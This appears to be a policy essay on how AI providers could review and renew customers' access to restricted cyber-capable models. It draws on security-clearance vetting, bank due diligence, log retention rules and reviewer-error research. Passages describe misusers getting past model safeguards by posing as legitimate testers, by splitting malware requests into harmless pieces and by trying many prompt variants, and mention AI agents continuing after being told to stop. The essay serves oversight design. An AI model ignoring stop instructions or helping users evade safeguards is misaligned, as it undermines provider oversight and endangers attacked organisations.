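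The government retired the old periodic reviews about two years before it expects to finish their replacement. There was a case for this, since the old reviews had been slow for years, and re-examining people with no sign of trouble left investigators less time for those flagged by an alert. But the government dropped the fixed review dates before anyone could show that the alerts were good enough to replace them.

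### Why banks wait for a reason

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, also requires American banks to keep monitoring customers after accepting them. Banks must understand the purpose of each customer relationship, watch for suspicious activity, and update customer information according to risk. They must also identify the people who own or control a company that opens an account, including anyone with a stake of 25 percent or more.

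FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), issued on 6 May, state that there is "no categorical requirement" for banks to update customer information on a continuous or periodic schedule. This answer dates from August 2020. If a bank's normal monitoring reveals a change that affects a customer's risk, such as a new owner, the bank must update its information and may have to reassess the customer. A periodic review doesn't by itself oblige the bank to ask about ownership again. Banks may still choose to review customers regularly based on risk, and many review their riskiest customers every year.

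The method depends on a baseline for comparison. When a customer opens an account, the bank learns roughly how many deposits and transfers to expect. If a small bakery unexpectedly starts to receive large payments from abroad, the bank has a reason to ask questions. It then needs to update only the information that has changed. If the bakery has moved, for example, a phone call to confirm the new address may be enough.

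This suits banks because they have many customers, most of them harmless, and they process the payments themselves. Asking millions of small businesses every year who owns them would produce mostly the same answers as the year before. Banks had complained about this kind of repetition under the original 2016 rule, which required them to identify a company's owners each time it opened a new account, even if it already had several. Compliance Alliance's *Grand Opening, Grand Closing* explains that FinCEN had rejected updates at fixed intervals and treated each new account as a natural time to ask.

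In February 2026 FinCEN let banks stop repeating these checks each time an existing customer opens a new account. A bank can now limit them to when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on what it was told, and when its own risk procedures require them. Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions* expected banks to welcome the change.

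The weakness is that some important events don't show up in payments. If a criminal buys the bakery and keeps the deposits looking normal for a year, the bank may have no reason to ask about the owner. FinCEN also lets a bank rely on what a company's representative says about ownership, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it. Even before the February order, a bank renewing a loan could accept a customer's promise to report changes instead of getting a new confirmation each time. OpenAI relies on a similar promise from its cyber customers.

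An AI provider has fewer customers in its restricted tiers than a bank has account holders, and one bad customer could do more damage. Both differences strengthen the case for asking customers about their ownership every year. A provider that deletes usage data after a month also has little to compare a customer's current behaviour with, unless it keeps a summary.

### What a date can still do

The government ended periodic reinvestigations but still requires a questionnaire on a fixed schedule. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), contractor employees with clearances at any level must submit a new one every five years. For someone with a Secret clearance, that is twice as often as before. DCSA wants current information directly from the person, partly because it improves the automated checks. A search under an old surname or in the wrong state can miss an arrest,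 and an investigator with an old address may waste days finding the person.

AI providers have the same reason to ask for fresh information. Suppose a hospital's account suddenly sends requests from Poland. The login may have been stolen, or the hospital may have hired a Polish security firm. If the hospital updated its list of staff, contractors and locations last month, the provider can quickly tell which happened and is less likely to cut off an innocent customer. Five years between updates would be far too long when a provider releases a new model every few months.

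A dishonest person can lie on a form. Alexis left out an arrest, but investigators found the omission by comparing his answers with fingerprint records. Records and disclosure are more useful together because the reviewer can check each against the other.

A person's need for classified information is harder to monitor automatically than their debts or arrests, and someone with neither may no longer need access. Under DCSA rules, when a contractor's employee no longer needs classified information but probably will again, the company removes their access but leaves their eligibility in place. Continuous vetting continues, so the person can return to classified work without starting again.

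AI providers could make the same distinction. A testing firm between contracts could stay approved but have its access switched off, then regain it within a day of showing a new contract. Expiry would then be much less trouble for an honest customer than a full reapplication, and it would also end access for firms that forgot to report the end of a contract.

The provider would have to keep monitoring approved customers while they weren't using the model, or check them again before they returned. DCSA's own monitoring has a small gap. Since April 2026, it has ended a person's enrolment in continuous vetting 45 days after they lose their link to a sponsoring security office (DCSA, *Continuous Vetting updates with DISS release 14.5*, 2026). They normally keep their eligibility, and if a new sponsor takes them on, DCSA enrols them again automatically without new forms. Record checks would probably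 then find an arrest made during the gap, but a new foreign business partner might not come to light until the next five-year questionnaire.

A renewal date is also a useful backstop, because a broken alert system looks much like one with nothing to report. GAO noted in 2025 that DCSA's director had confirmed that some people enrolled in continuous vetting were not being vetted. They held positions of public trust without access to secrets, but an AI provider could easily make the same mistake. For example, a customer might move to a new cloud account that the monitoring software doesn't cover and go months without an alert. With a renewal date, somebody would at least have to open the customer's file and notice that it was empty.

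The backstop works only if the reviewer looks at something new, because running the same search on the same database every year would miss the same things. Interviews were the part of a reinvestigation that didn't depend on databases, and they are most of what the government gave up. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2022) counted it as an advantage that deferring reinvestigations had greatly reduced interviews with holders and their employers. This saved a great deal of time, but colleagues noticed Ames's money and saw Teixeira reading things he shouldn't have, and a record search couldn't be relied on to find either.

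An AI provider could interview customers in the most dangerous tier as part of their reviews, and interview a few of its other customers at random. It should talk to people who use the model as well as the administrator who manages the account, since the administrator may have something to hide. The interviewer needs the authority to suspend access the same day. Teixeira's superiors already had the facts, and another conversation that ended in a warning would have made no difference.

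## What usage logs can show a reviewer

An interviewer at an AI provider checks a customer's answers mostly against the usage log, which may hold text from only the last month of a one-year grant of access. Some customers have contracts under which the provider never stores their prompts or the model's outputs.

### Six kinds of record

Suppose a firm called Larkfield, with twelve penetration testers, has a one-year grant of access that ends on 30 June. It told the provider that it tests hospital and bank networks under contract. A reviewer opens its file in mid-June.

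The prompts and outputs are the most useful part of the logs. They show which systems the testers asked about, what the model found and whether it wrote a working exploit. They can also help show who was responsible for an action, since AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, for example by carrying on after the user has told them to stop. If Larkfield's account attacked a system outside a test, the full conversation might show whether a tester ordered the attack or the agent did it unprompted.

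Timing and volume mostly show a reviewer what to ask about. If Larkfield normally sends 500 requests a day and sent 9,000 one Saturday night, somebody should find out why. But a hospital may have wanted its test run when few staff were online, and one instruction to an agent can produce thousands of requests.

Account and network data show who logged in, when and from where. A reviewer would need an explanation if a firm with twelve testers had fourteen active users, or if someone logged in from an unfamiliar location. Network addresses are less useful to the reviewer when the provider accepts only approved ones, as OpenAI normally does for GPT-6 Cyber, because everyone using Larkfield's office connection would appear at the same address.

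Safety flags mark content that an automated system considers harmful. Honest penetration testers will trigger many of them because they work with exploits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn approved customers that safeguards may still block legitimate security work. A reviewer can therefore conclude little from Larkfield's forty flags in a year without knowing how many requests it sent and what people found when they investigated the flags.

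The record of past enforcement includes earlier warnings and suspensions, how Larkfield explained them, and whether the problem came back. The customer's declared purpose helps the reviewer interpret everything else. For example, Larkfield's declared purpose covers an exploit for a hospital's login page but not one for a power station's control system, though Larkfield may have found a new client.

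Some records could show whether the customer still needs the grant. A Daybreak Red customer using the API has to select Daybreak in each request to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra. If OpenAI stores that setting, a reviewer could separate requests that used the special access from ordinary ones. A customer that had not used the special access for a year could probably manage without it.

### How long the records last

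Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for covered models, which include the public Fable models, took effect in June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the stored text can reveal, for example, someone sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

| Record | Anthropic's commercial products | OpenAI's API |
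|---|---|---|
| Unflagged prompts and outputs | 30 days (at least 30 for covered models) | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to two years | Up to 30 days, or longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Safety scores | Up to seven years for flagged chats | Same as the prompts and outputs |
| Saved conversations | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the customer deletes them |

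These are the standard arrangements, and either company may keep data longer if the law requires it.

A reviewer at an annual renewal would normally have unflagged text from only the last 30 days of the year. If, one weekend in October, a Larkfield tester attacked a company that was not a client and no filter flagged it, the text would be gone by mid-November. With a three-month term, the reviewer would have unflagged text from about a third of the period. Only a term of 30 days or less would give the reviewer text from the whole term.

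The reviewer might not have permission to read even that 8 percent. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them through a controlled route, and Anthropic gives the example of a conversation flagged by its automated systems. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. A routine renewal might not qualify as a reason for access, so Anthropic may need to change its rules before anyone could read a sample of unflagged conversations.

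A review could use flagged material instead. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets limits of two years for flagged text and seven years for safety scores, long enough to cover several annual terms. But these are maximums, so a reviewer can't count on finding everything. It is also a little unclear which text qualifies. Anthropic's page on covered models makes the exception for data under "a safety investigation", which sounds narrower than everything an automated system has flagged.

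Once a chat has been deleted, its score is hard to use because nobody can check whether the software was right to judge the chat a violation. Whoever investigates a flag should write down what they concluded and why while the text still exists. A note such as "Authorised test, contract seen" would be far more useful to Larkfield's reviewer than a number.

Customers also control part of the record. In Anthropic's business chat products, conversations can remain stored for years, but users can delete them at any time. Someone who misuses the model and deletes those conversations could therefore leave a shorter history than an honest customer who deletes nothing.

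A provider could fill much of the gap by summarising each customer's usage every month before deleting the text. The summary might give the number of requests, the kinds of work, the organisations whose systems the customer tested, and the outcome of each flag. Larkfield's reviewer would have twelve summaries and one month of text. Software could write the summaries without any employee reading the conversations, but if it labelled an attack as a test in October, nobody could correct the error in June because the text would have been deleted.

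### Zero data retention

Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Filters can still examine each request as it arrives. OpenAI offers ZDR to customers it approves and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception to ZDR, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

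ZDR applies to content. OpenAI separately defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, such as user profiles, usage statistics and bills. If Larkfield used ZDR, its reviewer could still see who had accounts and how much they used them, and might see alerts about single requests. But OpenAI's own records would not show the reviewer what any request was for.

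OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must first tell the customer in writing. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. This lets a provider collect better evidence before a doubtful renewal, but it can't recover records of what the customer did before the notice.

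Large organisations are more likely than individuals to have zero data retention (ZDR). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that ZDR never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans before June. A reviewer might therefore have a fuller record of a freelance researcher than of a bank with hundreds of users.

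### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic does not normally allow zero data retention (ZDR) with its covered models. Eligible customers can use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal applications, but only until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which leaves the monitoring data with the customer. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. Customers who want Anthropic's cyber tiers through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, must use EFS.

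Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store its usage data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen logins. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

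Sending warnings to the customer suits a large bank, whose security team wants to know if a thief is using an employee's login and has the staff to deal with it. It is a poor way to supervise a small firm whose owner is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the owner. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what Anthropic itself learns when its software raises a flag. A renewal reviewer would need to know at least how many flags there were and what the customer did about each one.

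The customer also decides how long to keep the data, according to The Stack. Larkfield could help a review by keeping a full year of text and showing it to the reviewer. But it could also delete records it didn't want anyone to see, as far as the system allows.

A provider could guard against this by storing a *hash* of each request as it arrived, instead of the text. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. At renewal, Larkfield would hand over the records the reviewer asked for, and the reviewer would check them against the stored codes to find any that were missing or altered. The provider could not recover deleted records from the codes, but it could require customers to keep their records until the review was over and treat a missing record as grounds for refusing renewal.

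### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Private Safety Processing* (PSP) is a similar system that gives the provider slightly more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed it in August. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure. An option still in development at the time would keep it on OpenAI's servers, under keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. When it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI staff see only the category and severity. Staff can use these to decide whether to act against the customer, who can share the text to appeal. GPT-6 Cyber customers that use Zero Data Retention must also set up PSP.

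The category and severity of alerts might be enough for a reviewer to notice a hospital that suddenly started writing exploits. They would be much less useful for reviewing Larkfield, which writes exploits every week. Its reviewer might find sixty serious alerts and be unable to tell from them whether all sixty came from authorised tests or one came from a real attack. To settle the question, Larkfield would have to show the reviewer its own records.

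In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says he thinks OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is workable, but that its results will be hard to verify. He does not regard PSP as a record for investigating incidents, and he thinks zero data retention (ZDR) moves the work of gathering evidence from the provider to the customer.

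Banks had to settle similar questions before they would use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of a group of bank security chiefs, who listed four questions: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. For a renewal reviewer, the answers are roughly as follows.

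| Arrangement | Who can read the text | Who could change or withhold it | What the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | Approved Anthropic staff, for example after a flag | Anthropic, until it deletes the text | That filters flagged any misuse in the months now deleted |
| Zero data retention | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy | The customer | Filters that judge one request at a time |
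| EFS with customer storage | The customer's staff and Anthropic's software | The customer | The customer's account of each flag |
| PSP | The customer's staff and OpenAI's software | The customer, which holds the data or the keys | The category and severity that the software assigned |

Technology can reduce this reliance on trust. With *remote attestation*, for example, a computer chip signs a statement of which program it is running, so a customer can check that the provider's monitoring software is the version they agreed to. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because each one changes the program that the customer has checked. Attestation mainly helps the customer check the provider, so it is of limited use to a renewal reviewer, who has to assess the customer.

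Outside experts might help by measuring how often alerts are wrong. A reviewer who couldn't read the text behind an alert would then at least know how much weight to give it. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, examine its safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure environment at the company for this work.

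### What monitoring has found so far

Most published cases of misuse involve models that anyone can use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop highlighted a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs.

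The report includes no cases of Mythos being misused, which is a mildly encouraging sign that its customers were vetted well. But few organisations had access, and only for a few months. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it found, so the report can't show how common misuse is.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways cases come to light: two inside the company (its detection tools and enforcement team) and two outside it (intelligence partners and public sources). For a firm like Larkfield, an outside tip could be more useful than all the alerts, because a company that says it never hired Larkfield supplies the one fact missing from the log. The tip has to arrive quickly, because the unflagged text will already be gone if the victim takes two months to notice the attack.

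Some misuse lasted long enough for a periodic review to matter. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam, long enough for three quarterly reviews. Other cases moved faster than any renewal cycle. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored spying operation against about 30 organisations and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts.

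The spies in the September case told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive testing. Larkfield's staff would truthfully say the same in their prompts.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by orchestration, or how well they coordinate the many steps of an attack, and no longer by technical skill. A reviewer should therefore follow how requests connect over days or weeks instead of looking for the single most alarming prompt. This requires stored text or a good summary of it; alerts about individual requests are not enough.

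### Comparing use with the declared purpose

The most detailed proposal for judging a pattern of use comes from biology. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so companies that host biological AI tools should pay more attention to who is using them. It borrows its method from banks' checks on customers.

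The scheme has three tiers. In the first, a university or other research institution vouches for the scientist. In the second, software compares each output with known pathogens and harmful functions. The third tracks the scientist's behaviour over time, looking for repeated flags, unusual patterns of access, and work that doesn't match the stated project. Signals add up until they pass a threshold, so no single event leads to a penalty. A person must review the case before the host suspends or revokes access.

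Feldman and colleagues use an example of two scientists to show how a declared purpose helps a reviewer. Both scientists generate similar virus-like proteins, so the reviewer could not tell the two cases apart from the outputs alone. One scientist is developing an influenza vaccine, and the reviewer lets the work continue. The other had said that the project was about mitochondrial genomes, and the mismatch leads to a closer review.

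The scheme is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a trial of it, so it is unclear how often it would flag honest scientists. Scientists often change direction. The mitochondria researcher, for example, may have joined a vaccine team and forgotten to report the change. Feldman and colleagues describe the institution's request for access as a one-time step, which limits paperwork but lets the stated purpose go out of date. Renewals would give the scientist a regular chance to correct it.

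The method works only if the purpose is specific. "Authorised penetration testing" would cover almost anything Larkfield might do, including a real attack. A list of its clients, the systems in each contract and the dates of each test would be much better. Software could compare the targets in the log with that list every day and flag any mismatches. If Larkfield wants to keep its clients confidential, the software could run in Larkfield's own cloud and report only the mismatches.

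### What the log leaves out

Even a complete log would not show whether Larkfield had permission to test a system. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authority to test. Permission comes from a contract, and an attacker can paste a forged one into a prompt. A real contract can also expire during a test, after which the same requests may be criminal. The reviewer has to confirm the contract with the client, using contact details that did not come from Larkfield.

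The provider also cannot see what a customer does with an output after delivery. Larkfield could find a flaw during a proper test, report it to the hospital, and later sell it to a criminal, and the log would show only legitimate work. In October 2025 OpenAI described Russian-speaking criminals who, when its models refused to write malware, asked for pieces of code that were not harmful in themselves. OpenAI thought they probably assembled the pieces elsewhere.

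Someone may also spread work over several accounts or providers so that no single log looks suspicious. Anthropic and OpenAI both look for patterns across accounts, but neither can search the other's records. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts share a list of users whose access they have revoked. The list would help only after one host had caught the person. A mistaken entry could shut an innocent scientist out of every major tool at once, so hosts would need a quick way to correct errors.

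### The privacy objection

A thief who copied Larkfield's log could attack every client, because it contains details of unpatched flaws in hospital networks and perhaps working exploits. The clients never agreed to let an AI company hold this information. Law firms and drug companies have similar worries about privileged documents and safety reports, which only certain people may see. Banks told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data means notifying customers and rewriting contracts.

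Anthropic replies that the risk is small and the data is necessary. It says that it limits how long it keeps text and who can read it, and that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Gogia agrees that some data is necessary, since any system that detects a pattern over time has to store something. He thinks the dispute is about how much original text the provider needs in addition to the alerts.

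EFS and PSP answer most of the objection for ordinary business use, where the main danger is often a stolen login or a rogue employee. They are less convincing for the most dangerous tiers, where the customer itself may also be dishonest. It seems fair to ask more of a firm that has chosen to apply for a model that writes exploits, and it can still use the public version if it finds the conditions too intrusive.

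The provider can ask for more without keeping a copy of everything. Larkfield could hold its own log for the whole term and, at renewal, open its records of a few tests the reviewer chooses. An independent assessor with suitable clearance could read them on Larkfield's premises and report only whether the work matched the contracts. Larkfield would need its clients' consent, which it could get most easily by adding a clause to its testing contracts before the work began.

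## What a clean record proves

Suppose an assessor reads the records of a few of Larkfield's tests and finds nothing wrong. The easier it would be for a dishonest firm to pass the same check, the less the provider has learned. If nearly all dishonest firms would pass, it has learned very little.

### Ten guilty customers in ten thousand

A renewal review can mistakenly pass a guilty customer or flag an innocent one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real misuse it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of innocent customers it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all customers under review who misused their access. No AI provider appears to have published these figures for its restricted tiers, so the numbers in the calculations below are illustrative.

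Suppose ten of a provider's 10,000 customers are misusing their access, and its review catches 80 percent of misusers but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The review flags eight of the ten misusers and about 200 of the other 9,990 customers. Only about 4 percent of the flagged customers are misusers, so a provider that cut off everyone flagged would lose about 25 innocent customers for each misuser.

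The other 9,792 customers pass, including two guilty ones. For a customer that passes, the chance of misuse falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,900. This is an improvement, but the provider could already be 99.9 percent sure before the review that any given customer was innocent.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used almost the same example to assess the polygraph, which Aldrich Ames passed twice. With ten spies among 10,000 employees, a test strict enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Fienberg, who chaired the report's committee, explained in his press statement *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) that a test lenient enough to fail only about 40 people would miss eight of the ten spies. The stricter test has a false positive rate of about 16 percent, so the 2 percent assumed for the AI provider may be too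 low.

The council found that the base rate affects these results far more than the accuracy of the test does. In one of its examples, half of the people taking a polygraph are guilty, and 81 percent of those who fail are lying. If only one in 1,000 is guilty, 0.4 percent of those who fail the same test are lying. Similarly, if an AI provider reviewed only customers that an outsider had complained about, and half of those complaints were justified, about 98 percent of the customers flagged by the illustrative review would be guilty. A review that works poorly for screening everyone can therefore still be a good way to follow up a complaint.

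### Adding an independent check

Suppose the provider phones the clients of all 208 flagged customers to ask whether they authorised the work. If the calls are as accurate as the log review and the two checks' errors are independent, the calls will flag an average of 6.4 of the eight guilty customers and four of the 200 innocent ones. About 62 percent of the customers who fail both checks are guilty, compared with 4 percent of all those flagged by the log review.

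The calls also clear some guilty customers, so an average of 3.6 of the original ten now escape, up from two. The provider could instead phone every customer's clients and investigate anyone who failed either check. It would then catch an average of 9.6 of the ten, but it would also investigate about 400 innocent customers.

A colleague who rereads the same logs is not an independent check, because an honest firm that tests power stations at three in the morning will look odd to both readers. If the colleague agreed with half of the mistaken flags, only about 6 percent of the customers flagged by both would be guilty. The phone calls are a better check because the client knows something that isn't in the log.

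### Three hundred clean sessions

A reviewer usually can't read every session. Suppose a bank's security team had 100,000 sessions with the model, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the sessions were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the sessions were bad.

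When a reasonably large random sample contains no bad items, the 95 percent upper limit on the overall rate of bad items is about 3 divided by the sample size. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a clean sample of 300 sessions, the limit is 3/300, or 1 percent. But 1 percent of 100,000 sessions is 1,000, which is plenty for an attacker.

If only ten of the bank's sessions were bad, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 3 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, the reviewer would have to read nearly 26,000 sessions. At two minutes each, that would take more than 860 hours, compared with ten hours for 300.

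The limit also covers only the sessions from which the reviewer drew the sample. If the provider has kept only the last month of text, 300 clean sessions show nothing about the other eleven months of the year. The reviewer should therefore write "read 300 sessions from June, found no misuse" in the customer's file. If the note reads only "no misuse", next year's reviewer may think someone checked the whole year.

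### Choosing sessions by risk

Software can improve the odds by ranking sessions by how suspicious they look. If the top 1,000 include eight of the bank's ten bad sessions, a reviewer who reads a random 300 of those 1,000 has about a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one of the eight, in the same ten hours.

This assumes that the software can detect misuse. If the bad sessions look just like approved work, the ranking is no better than random selection, and the chance drops back to about 3 percent. If the customer has learned what raises the score, all ten may rank below the top 1,000, and the reviewer would see none of them.

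The reviewer could read 250 sessions from the top 1,000 and 50 at random from the rest. If the ranking works, this lowers the chance of seeing a bad session only from 94 to 90 percent. The random 50 might reveal a common kind of misuse that the software doesn't recognise. They are a weak safeguard, though, because 50 clean sessions only rule out a misuse rate above about 6 percent.

### Three clean renewals

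Whether a customer that has passed three annual reviews is safer than one that has passed a single review depends on why reviews miss misuse. Suppose that any of the ten guilty customers who pass continue their misuse for three years.

| Why reviews miss misuse | Guilty customers left after one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck, with a fresh 80 percent chance of a catch each time | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
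| A blind spot that every review shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For example, if two of the ten customers disguise their attacks as authorised tests and no reviewer ever phones a client to check, both will pass review every year.

People can also repeat their own mistakes. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. With one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, almost double the 6.8 percent expected if the errors were independent. With another type, repeated misses were no more common than expected by chance. A provider can't assume its reviewers will follow either pattern, so it would probably learn more by changing its method between reviews, for example by reading logs one year and phoning clients the next.

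A clean review is much better evidence when the provider understands the customer's ordinary work. Suppose a hospital uses the model only to check patches on 40 servers, and the provider has a list of those servers. A request about any other machine would stand out, so a review might catch 95 percent of misuse with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If the provider initially put the chance of misuse at 1 in 1,000, one clean review would lower that estimate to about 1 in 20,000.

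Larkfield, by contrast, attacks new systems every week under contracts that the provider may never have seen. If a review of Larkfield would catch only 30 percent of misuse, with a false positive rate of 2 percent, a clean result lowers the chance of misuse only to about 1 in 1,400. Larkfield would need about nine clean reviews with independent errors to earn as much confidence as the hospital does with one. It would need fewer if it provided a list of its clients and test dates.

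### People looking for rare things

These calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a bad session will recognise it. Experiments suggest that people often overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for targets in crowded pictures, somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

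In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. When 2 percent of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 31 percent of the tools. A group that could press a key to correct its previous answer missed only 10 percent. Many people noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". They answered in less than three seconds on average, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on a session might avoid this mistake. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained why radiologists miss tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

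A later hospital study suggests that rarity matters even when experts take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

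Reading emails is closer to reading logs. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to handle, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Sawyer and Hancock point out that as software blocks more attacks, people become worse at spotting those that get through. Reviewers at an AI provider with good filters would have the same problem.

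Bad sessions could be much rarer than 1 percent. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Gamers may be less careful than security staff, but the bank's ten bad sessions would make up only 0.01 percent of its log.

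Researchers have struggled to stop people from missing rare targets in visual searches. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the problem, showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at made no difference, and having two people search gave mixed results. In their own experiments, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues added pictures with known targets and told people afterwards where the target was. This reduced misses, but mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. Bursts of frequent targets also helped in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, but they increased false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve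 sensitivity over having two people screen.

Boredom may be much of the reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Short shifts might therefore help log reviewers, though the experiment didn't test this.

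A provider could plant fake examples of misuse in the logs its reviewers read, as many countries do with images of weapons in airport X-rays. Even if this didn't make the reviewers more alert, it would show how much they miss. If they found 60 of 100 planted examples, the provider could estimate that they catch about 60% of misuse, at least for the kinds it had thought of.

### Approving out of habit

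A reviewer may also renew access without looking closely. Many companies hold periodic *access reviews*, in which managers confirm which computer systems each employee still needs. Groll and colleagues studied one such review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees (reprinted in Kern, 2026). The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. They kept access in 93.9 percent of them, removed it in 1.2 percent and gave no answer in 4.8 percent.

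A low removal rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the access may have been appropriate, and this organisation held a review every quarter. But Groll and colleagues also found mistakes, using software they wrote to compare each decision with what other reviewers would probably have done. They ran it on one large application, where it flagged 33 suspicious approvals, and experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 were wrong. The software used strict settings, so it probably missed many other mistakes.

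In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten experts how much access in medium and large organisations is unnecessary. The average answer was 22.8 percent, far above the 1.2 percent that Groll's reviewers removed. The experts' figure is only an estimate, and two of the four researchers work for a company that sells access-management software.

Their experiment is stronger evidence. They gave 102 people, mostly students, a description of a fictional marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of which were unnecessary. The participants had all the information they needed and no colleagues to upset. They still kept 56 percent of the permissions, and more than a fifth of those were unnecessary.

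The researchers also varied the default answer. Some participants saw every permission already marked "accept", some saw "reject", and others had to choose for themselves. Those who started from "reject" removed more permissions but were no more accurate. Similarly, if access to an AI model expires by default, reviewers may end more grants without getting any better at choosing which ones to end.

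Baumer and colleagues point out that when a manager wrongly removes access, someone complains quickly and the manager takes the blame. When a manager wrongly approves it, probably nobody notices, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility. This imbalance could be larger at an AI provider, where the person complaining would be a paying customer.

An audit found the same habit at the US tax service, where managers had to review their employees' access every year. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Managers and System Administrators Need to Limit Employees’ Access to Computer Systems* (2005) checked 652 active accounts on five systems and found that 139 of the users, or 21 percent, no longer needed access. Of these, 54 had left the service, one more than two years earlier, and someone had used five of the accounts after their owners left. More than half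 of the 139 were on a single system.

The auditors identified the unnecessary accounts by asking the employees' managers. The managers could answer correctly when asked about a particular person, but they had not acted on what they knew during the year. An AI provider could copy the auditors by picking a few renewals at random each month and asking the reviewer to explain them.

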